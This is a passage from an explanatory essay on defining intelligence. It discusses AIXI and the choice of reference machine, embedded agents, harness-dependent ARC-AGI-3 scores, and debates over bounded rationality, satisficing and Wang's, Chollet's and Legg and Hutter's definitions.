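Adding exploration reduces the problem. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, explores enough that its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from the situation it has reached, whichever reference machine is used. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. An agent can meet it by entering a trap, where even the best policy earns little and is easy to find. BayesExp also has to explore even when it estimates that exploring is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what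 a good standard would be, and regard AIXI as a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter themselves say. If researchers could agree on which machines are natural, they could exclude the rest.

Markus Müller made the best-known attempt. He considered moving at random from one machine to another, going more often to machines that are easy to simulate on the current one. If the share of time spent at each machine became stable, it would measure how natural that machine is. Müller found that no stable set of shares exists.

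One could instead require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter object that somebody has to choose the ordinary machine. Judging by their figures, the limit on length would also have to be strict to exclude machines like the one in the example with the probability of 5/6. That machine, which produces the threat, needs at most 3 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include the foolish policy, but a policy such as doing nothing takes very little space.

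Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that agents' relative scores can change with the reference machine. They proposed limiting the number of internal states and symbols the machine may have, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents' scores. The later theorems don't refute this expectation, because they concern machines with no such limit, but it remains unproven.

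Agreeing on a machine wouldn't satisfy critics who reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor in the mathematical definition.

Bruce Edmonds had argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, all methods do equally well on average when all problems have equal weights. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal. They are right, but this also means that any agent that scores higher than random guessing does so only because of the unequal weights.

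### An agent that its environment computes

AIXI is also separate from every environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their mind. People can unplug a real computer, rewrite its software or give it more memory, but AIXI has no way to represent any of this happening to itself.

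In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world in stages. They first combined Legg and Hutter's measure with bounded optimality, so that the agent had limited time and memory for each action but could rewrite its own program.

Next they let the environment read and change the agent's program and memory. This alone rules out an agent that does at least as well as every other agent in the long run in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its program and gives it no reward, while giving all other agents full reward.

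At this stage a separate computer with unlimited power still ran the agent. Orseau and Ring finally removed that computer, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's computations. The agent is then just a pattern of bits in the environment, and its designer's only decision is which bits to start with. If π<sub>1</sub> is the initial pattern and *l* its greatest permitted length, the best agent is

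$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

ρ is the probability that the environment produces the pattern π<sub>*t*</sub> given the patterns so far. The utility function *u* scores the whole series of patterns, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much step *t* counts. The formula no longer has a term for the agent's action, because the agent's actions are part of what the environment does.

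Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Lewandowski and colleagues also used. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and earns 1 for each step that the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose a glider will hit it at step 50. One initial pattern needs 80 steps to compute the perfect dodge, so it scores 50. Another moves roughly out of the way at once and lasts until step 200. The second scores higher without any separate time limit or penalty for thinking.

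But someone still has to supply *u*, γ, ρ and *l*. For ρ, Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution like AIXI's, biased by what people already know about the world, so someone must again choose a reference machine. The boundary of the agent may also blur after the first step, so it can be unclear what is being scored. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

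### Bennett's objection and his alternative

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the dependence on the machine to the separation between agent and world. He describes three layers: a mind, an interpreter that runs it, and the reality in which it acts. A mind's performance depends on the interpreter, just as a file that is a working program on one computer can be gibberish on another. AIXI is the best mind only if it runs on the interpreter that the measure uses, so Bennett calls claims about AIXI's behaviour subjective.

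He proposes to treat the whole universe as the interpreter, and mind, body and surroundings as parts of what it runs, so that no separate interpreter stands between the mind and its world. This follows enactivism, the view in cognitive science that organisms think using their bodies and surroundings. On this view, when someone does a sum with pen and paper, the paper is part of the thinking.

Bennett also replaces simplicity with what he calls weakness. An agent learns from examples of correct decisions in a task, and several models may fit them. The weakest is the one an agent can use to complete the most tasks. Suppose a robot has opened a red, a blue and a green door by pushing. "Push red, blue and green doors" and "push doors" both fit, but the second is weaker because it also covers yellow doors, so Bennett's agent prefers it. If the agent's machinery is finite, a program can find the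 weakest model, whereas no program can always find the shortest description. Bennett reports a proof that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for optimal behaviour in his framework, and experiments in which weak models did better than short ones.

Weakness depends on how one counts tasks, however. Someone who treats each colour of door as a separate task will get a different total from someone who treats all doors as one. Bennett answers that the agent's physical machinery determines the basic vocabulary, so nobody has to invent it. That may settle the matter in principle, but researchers who calculate weakness still have to describe the machinery, and they may describe it differently. Bennett also assumes that some process has labelled past decisions "good enough" or not, which is a form of satisficing. His paper does not address how that process sets the standard.

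### AIXI among its equals

A world that contains a second AIXI causes a more technical problem. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXIs meet, neither therefore considers the environment it is actually in. In the stag hunt, two such hunters would each have ruled out, before the first hunt, that the other was an agent like itself. An average over all computable environments therefore leaves out some worlds that contain more than one perfect agent.

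Reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2015, avoids this by giving agents and environments access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle". The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate it better the longer the program runs, but they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation.

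Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct change, called joint AIXI. It predicts its actions and percepts as a single series, and so treats its own behaviour as part of the world. They tested it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They proved that for some series of choices, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. No program could produce such a series, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own choices would form one. If its probabilities are adjusted to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment.

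### One model, two harnesses

Scores on a current test of AI systems similarly depend on something besides the model being tested. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on finishing the games and on how few actions the player needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two main scores for the model, 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

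A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model receives from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

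| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The harness also affects which effort level looks best. Maximum effort scores higher than high effort with the Standard harness but 1.3 points lower with the Provider Adapter, though that 1.3-point difference could be chance.

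The score measures the model and harness together, because neither produces a policy alone. The harness controls how much of the percept history reaches the model when it acts. One bit of memory likewise improved the corridor robot's results. If one of two models has better memory, their scores don't show which model is better. TNW admits it made this mistake in its launch coverage, which compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing conversations.

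ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which may matter more to customers who use those features.

Changing the harness is only partly like changing the reference machine, because it changes how the agent behaves rather than how much weight each environment gets. ARC Prize's choice of games is a closer counterpart to those weights. ARC Prize says that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

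### How much choice is left

Once someone has chosen a reference machine, Legg and Hutter's formula specifies what "the best possible action" leaves undefined. It specifies the environments and their probabilities, and each environment specifies its own rewards and their timing. Every agent then has a definite score, even if nobody can calculate it.

A machine must still be chosen, but one can work out how much the choice matters. Suppose people agree to allow only machines whose complexities differ from those of some standard machine by at most *c* bits. Each weight can then change by a factor of at most 2<sup>*c*</sup>. Let X's total be the sum of the weighted rewards by which it beats Y on the standard machine, counting only environments where X does better, and define Y's total the same way. If X's total is more than 2<sup>2*c*</sup> times Y's, X ranks higher on every permitted machine,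 because changing machines can shrink X's total and grow Y's by a factor of at most 2<sup>*c*</sup> each.

In the example with complexities of 2 and 4, X's total is only four times Y's, so machines that differ by 2 bits can reverse the ranking. If the complexities were 2 and 7, X's total would be 32 times Y's, which is more than the required 16, so X would stay ahead on all of these machines. But if the permitted machines can differ by 100 bits, X's total must be more than 2<sup>200</sup> times Y's to guarantee that X stays ahead. Somebody also still has to choose the standard machine and the limit on how much other machines can differ from it.

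## Whether limits belong in the definition of intelligence

Universal intelligence has no term for the amount of computing an agent does, and the agent at the top of the scale, AIXI, does an unlimited amount. Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits out. One definition they collected, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They called adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong".

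### The case against mentioning limits

Their main argument is a dilemma.

1. Limits on computing are either an unavoidable part of reality or not.
2. If they are unavoidable, every agent has them, and mentioning them in the definition doesn't change which agents count as intelligent.
3. If they are avoidable, someone might find a new kind of computation and build machines vastly more powerful than any we know.
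4. It would be odd to say that such machines weren't intelligent.
5. Therefore a definition that mentions limits is either superfluous or wrong.

They also imagine a rat with a human's ability to learn and solve problems.

1. If using fewer resources made an agent more intelligent, then of two agents with equal abilities, the one with the smaller brain would be more intelligent.
2. The rat would have human abilities and a much smaller brain.
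3. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a human.
4. Therefore people don't judge intelligence relative to the resources an agent uses.

A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400. If intelligence were ability divided by brain weight, a rat with the same ability as a person would be 700 times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing a key goal of AI, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence, much as an engineer distinguishes a car's speed from its fuel consumption.

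### Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang takes the opposite view in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient for a problem if the system knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and resources are sufficient if they allow the system to run that procedure.

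Wang's definition requires a system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open to new tasks. A finite system has a roughly constant speed and memory, and has to manage them itself. An ordinary computer doesn't do this. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a full disk, where the user has to decide what to delete before saving a file. Working in real time means that tasks can arrive at any moment, each with its own time pressure. An ordinary algorithm that needs 3 seconds gives no result after 2 seconds and no better result after 7. Being open means accepting any task or information that comes in a form the system can read, even if it conflicts with what the system believes or exceeds its present skills.

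Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to deal with the future, within the lifetime of a single system. An adjustment is adaptive if past experience supported it, even if it makes things worse because the future turns out to be unlike the past. He contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in machines.

Suppose a drawbridge opens either early or late each morning, and two robots predict which. One always predicts "early". The other predicts that today will be like yesterday, and guesses on the first morning. The table gives the average number of correct predictions in 100 mornings.

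| Bridge schedule | Always predicts "early" | Predicts the same as yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Always early | 100 | 99.5 |
| Starts early, switches every 20 mornings | 60 | 95.5 |
| Decided by a coin toss each morning | 50 | 50 |

These results match Wang's expectation that instinct does as well as or better than intelligence in an unchanging environment, that intelligence does better in one that changes fairly slowly, and that neither helps in chaos. Neither robot meets his whole definition of intelligence, because neither accepts new kinds of task, but the second does adapt, even on the coin-toss schedule, where adapting brings no benefit.

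### Does the dilemma defeat Wang's definition?

Legg and Hutter's dilemma works against a definition that only requires an intelligent system to be finite, because that requirement excludes nothing if every real system is finite. But Wang requires the system's knowledge and resources to be insufficient, which does exclude some real systems. A program that sorts names has finite memory, but it knows a correct procedure and usually has enough resources to run it, so it isn't intelligent under Wang's definition. Wang makes the same distinction when comparing his view with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. A system with bounded resources can always have enough if it refuses every task it can't handle, and Wang's definition rules out that strategy.

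The argument from powerful machines is also weaker than it looks. A machine a million times faster than any we have would still be far too slow to search a chess game to its end. As long as people can give a machine tasks that exceed its resources, it can be intelligent in Wang's sense. Only a machine with enough knowledge and resources for every task would fail to qualify. Wang accepts this result. He thinks people don't usually regard it as intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

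The rat example counts against defining intelligence as performance per watt, but not against Wang's definition. Wang makes insufficient resources a condition of intelligence and doesn't divide ability by resources, so he has no reason to rank the rat above a human.

Wang has his own argument against leaving limits out.

1. A theory may leave out details of its subject, but not a feature that defines it.
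2. Having to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources is a defining feature of intelligence.
3. AIXI has unlimited resources.
4. A limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources.
5. Therefore a theory of AIXI is not a theory of intelligence, and closeness to AIXI is a poor standard for real systems.

The argument depends on the claim about the defining feature of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter deny. Wang supports the claim by appealing to how people use the word, and adds that all the intelligence tests he knows of have an explicit or implicit time limit. Legg and Hutter could answer that examiners need time limits for practical reasons, and that a person who finishes sooner performs better.

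Whether limited systems come to resemble unlimited ones depends on whether we compare their methods or their scores. In the earlier example with three decision procedures, an agent that gets more time should switch from the medium procedure to the slow one. This changes its method completely, because the medium procedure isn't an unfinished version of the slow one, but its score rises with the time available. Wang regards intelligence as a way of solving problems, so the change of method matters to him. Legg and Hutter judge a system only by how well it performs in a wide range of environments, so only the score matters to them.

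This disagreement about methods and results explains most of the dispute, and no experiment could settle it. Wang claims only that Legg and Hutter's definition differs from his and many others, not that it is wrong. He compares definitions using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria for scientific concepts: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but has doubts about its similarity to ordinary usage and its fruitfulness. He also admits that researchers weigh the criteria subjectively.

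### Does a solved problem still need intelligence?

Wang's view has the strange-sounding consequence that solving a problem no longer takes intelligence once engineers have found a practical algorithm for it, because the machine that runs the algorithm has sufficient knowledge and resources. AI researchers have long complained about the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a task "AI" as soon as a computer can do it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* says this is "just fair", because computation is then enough to do the task.

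It would be much stranger if people stopped being intelligent whenever they did something they had mastered. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), William Rapaport's commentary on Wang's paper, reports Daniel Schlegel's observation that the word "capacity" in Wang's definition avoids this problem. A student needs intelligence to figure out long division. A year later she divides by routine, but she is still intelligent because she could adapt if she met something new.

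Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, reads Wang the same way. He says people do many things by rote, but we would hardly call them intelligent if they did nothing else. He thinks the definition explains the AI effect, because conventional software can't create new programs for itself, whatever its makers call it.

Wang's definition requires the capacity to adapt, so a machine that can no longer learn doesn't qualify. Suppose a chess program improves by playing against itself for a month, and an engineer then copies it onto a second computer with the learning switched off. Both computers play equally well that day, but only the original can still adapt, so only the original could qualify as intelligent. People who judge intelligence by performance would see no difference until the opponents or the rules changed.

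Wang anticipates another objection, that any system that handles a task well must have had enough knowledge and resources to do so. Wang replies that the system lacked them when it started the task, and that the definition concerns the system's overall situation, not each task separately. A detective who solves a case has enough evidence by the end, but she started without a procedure that was certain to find it.

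### Bees, composers and sand

Other commentators tested the definition on agents it seems to misclassify. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that dealing with scarcity is a key sign of intelligence, and that nematode worms can thrive without much intelligence because their goals are simple and their surroundings stable. But they describe two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition may leave out.

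They call the first a Resilient Expert, a system with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short of what it needs. Honeybees come close to this in navigation. They use landmarks and the sun's position, can rely on polarised light when the sky is overcast, and track their own speed and direction. A bee rarely if ever lacks what it needs to find its way, yet its navigation seems intelligent.

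The other is a Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are like this to some extent, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without our culture and its technology. They suggest that the definition give more weight to how difficult a system's tasks are and how well it does them.

Wang could count the composer as intelligent. Nobody has a procedure that reliably produces a great symphony, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge whenever he writes one. His helplessness in the kitchen shows that he adapts badly there, but Wang allows degrees of intelligence.

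Wang's assumption applies to a system's whole situation, so a bee that navigates easily may still face scarcity elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this answer with a harder case, the Resilient Expert, which has plentiful knowledge and resources in every domain. If the expert learned its skills and can still learn, it keeps the capacity to adapt. If evolution or an engineer supplied all its skills, Wang would call them instinct, however impressive they are. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to include success in the definition, but then has to say which tasks count and how much.

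Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objects that Wang's definition isn't exact. Its key phrases are clear only after two and a half pages of explanation, and "adapt to its environment" doesn't by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks. Stone accepts it as one definition among many, but opposes using any narrow definition to decide what counts as AI research.

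Thórisson considers Wang's definition of intelligence the most important so far, but he also finds "adaptation" too broad. Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt through natural selection, but neither process involves thinking. He therefore requires adaptation to be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or someone else can freely impose conditions on it. For example, a person washing dishes can decide, or be asked, to break none, to finish before noon, or both. Arbitrary goals can't be imposed on natural selection in this way.

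### Replacing "best" with "good enough"

Wang says that no solution is absolutely correct or optimal under his assumptions, since the future is open and a system under time pressure must always ignore some possibilities. But he also describes rationality as getting "the best allowed by the available knowledge and resources", so his account faces the same questions as bounded optimality about which programs the system could have run and how to score them. Wang replies to Russell that an intelligent system assembles a new process for each problem, under time pressure it can't predict, rather than selecting a program from a given set. This makes the best process harder to identify, but calling it the best still implies a comparison with other processes.

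Simon's alternative to optimisation was satisficing, in which an agent stops searching once an option meets its standard. Satisficing may still involve optimisation, depending on how the standard is set.

Suppose Maya is looking for a flat. Each flat she views is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes time and trouble, which she counts as a loss of 2 points. She takes the first flat that meets her standard.

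| Standard | Average value of the flat she takes | Average number of viewings | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 2 | 71 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 |

The best standard is 80, because at that level another viewing would improve the result by an average of 2 points, equal to the 2 points deducted for each viewing. If Maya chooses her standard by this calculation, she satisfices when choosing a flat but has optimised the standard she applies.

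Maya could choose her standard in other ways. Simon suggested that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't. Maya could start at 95 and lower it after several disappointments, without working out that 80 was best. Or her needs could set the standard, for example if she must have a flat with step-free access. Neither method requires an optimum. But if satisficing is to define intelligence, some standards have to be unacceptable. Otherwise, a person who takes the first flat she sees, whatever its condition, satisfices perfectly with a standard of zero. To explain what is wrong with that standard, we have to compare its results with those of other standards or with a need from outside the procedure.

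AI programs have always used heuristics that give good-enough answers. Rapaport describes a heuristic as a precise algorithm for a different problem, whose solution is good enough for the original one. He admits that "good enough" is subjective, and quotes a definition that says a good-enough solution is, hopefully, arbitrarily close to the optimum. Under that definition, whether a solution is good enough depends on how close it is to the optimum.

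Christopher Cherniak's minimal rationality sets a lower limit instead. An agent must take some of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and make some of the inferences that follow from them, but not necessarily all. If Maya wants a quiet flat and believes that one of two similar flats is noisy, she should at least sometimes choose the other. This is a sensible demand to make of real people. Checking 100 independent beliefs for consistency by testing every combination of true and false would take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second.

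Cherniak's "some" doesn't presuppose an optimum, but it is vague. An agent that drew a thousand trivial conclusions and missed the one that mattered would still have made some of the right inferences. If we require the important ones, we need a way to measure importance, and an inference is usually important because it leads to better action. We also can't use a minimum to rank the agents that meet it, so it could be one condition of intelligence but not a measure of it.

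### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the knowledge a system starts with, the experience it receives and how far it must generalise, so a system scores low if its makers supplied the skill. Wang similarly worries that engineers can build or train a program to do well on an IQ test even if it can't do or learn anything else.

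The argument about the rat doesn't refute this kind of efficiency, because Chollet counts experience, not brain tissue. If a rat learned chess from ten games and a person needed a thousand to reach the same strength, many people would call the rat more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, since an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward.

But one can't say how efficiently a system acquired a skill without saying how much skill was required. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same game.

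| System | Games needed to win 60% | Games needed to win 80% |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | Never reaches it |
| Q | 400 | 900 |

With a pass mark of 60 per cent, P is four times as efficient as Q, but at 80 per cent only Q acquires the skill. Chollet gives one version of his formula for reaching a sufficient level and another for reaching the best possible level. The pass mark plays the same role as Maya's standard for flats, while the second version explicitly reintroduces the optimum. Both versions use the lengths of shortest programs to measure what a system already knows and how hard it is to generalise, so their results depend on a reference machine, as universal intelligence does. They also depend on the choice of tasks and their weights.

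### Can the right standard be one that nobody can meet?

Philosophers have discussed a general form of this problem using the principle that "ought" implies "can". For example, nobody ought to be in two places at once, because nobody can be. The argument applies to perfect rationality as follows.

1. If perfect rationality is the right standard, agents ought always to take the action with the highest expected utility.
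2. An agent ought to do something only if it can.
3. No real agent can always take the action with the highest expected utility.
4. Therefore perfect rationality is not the right standard for real agents.

Defenders of ideal standards can answthat we can measure agents against a standard without requiring them to meet it. A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can't turn more than half of its heat into work, and no real engine reaches that limit. Engineers still use the limit to judge that an engine with 40 per cent efficiency is good, and nobody blames the engine for falling 10 percentage points short. People judge beliefs in the same way. A man with the delusion that his neighbours are spying on him is irrational to believe it, even if he can't stop.

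In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen argues that a person's degrees of belief should ideally obey the laws of probability, and that this remains an ideal even though human minds can't fully achieve it. In "Why Ideal Epistemology?", Jennifer Carr distinguishes evaluations that ignore human limits from those that most people can satisfy most of the time, and argues that the first kind is worth studying. If these are different kinds of evaluation, a person can fully satisfy the second kind while falling short on the first.

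Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable measure with a similar comparison, to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no one can test a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define a concept in the strongest and cleanest way and accept that tests will only approximate it.

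These replies make it reasonable to use perfect rationality as a measure, but trying to imitate it can still make a real agent perform worse. On mornings when the drawbridge is down, a perfectly rational robot takes the canal path. A real robot that spends time working through its timetable to do the same is slower on average than one that always takes the road. Similarly, a part that would raise an engine's efficiency can make the engine too heavy to use.

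The replies also don't rescue the strict definition. Christensen and Carr defend ideals of rationality, but we can accept such an ideal and still call agents that fall short of it "intelligent". A defender might compare the word to "flat". No table is perfectly flat, but we call a table flat if its bumps don't matter for our purposes, and we might likewise call an agent intelligent if its actions are close enough to the best ones. This reading is reasonable, but it no longer requires the best action, and someone has to choose how close is close enough, just as Maya has to choose her standard.

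### Judging agents by what was reasonable at the time

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad takes up Simon's proposal that a theory of limited agents should start with how they inquire, and only then turn to what they believe or choose. This fits his earlier verdict that the hotel guest's way of choosing was rational although her booking was not. We can expect a limited agent to use a sensible method even when we can't expect it to find the best answer. But his account of rational inquiry is consequentialist, so it still has to compare ways of inquiring by their results.

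Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's ideas to AI agents that plan their own actions. Computer scientists usually ask whether a program's output meets its specification, and treat the resources it used as a separate matter. Foster suggests that the quality of an agent's decision may depend on the information, time and resources the agent had when deciding. If so, an agent can behave correctly and still fail to reach its goal.

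He lists several ways to make this precise, two of which differ in whether they compare the agent with the optimum. A regret bound limits how far an agent may fall below the best policy with full information, while a satisficing criterion sets a minimum result, adjusted for the agent's circumstances. In the drawbridge example, a robot that always knew the state of the bridge would average a utility of 46. Always taking the road averages 40, a regret of 6, and always taking the canal path averages 38, a regret of 8. Both policies meet a minimum of 35, but only taking the road meets a regret bound of 7.

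Foster also gives the example of an agent that looks after a company's cloud computers. It notices a fault, rents more machines and runs diagnostic tools, but sees the bill only after exceeding its budget. Whether it acted reasonably depends on what it could have found out about prices, how urgent the fault was and how long it had to decide. An auditor with good records could answer these questions without knowing the best possible response. But the auditor would have to decide whether the agent's information includes everything it ever received or only what it still remembered, and how much checking a reasonable agent would have done before spending the money. To prevent serious harm, Foster recommends using a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent rather than relying on such judgements. A budget control, for example, can block a purchase whatever the agent has decided.
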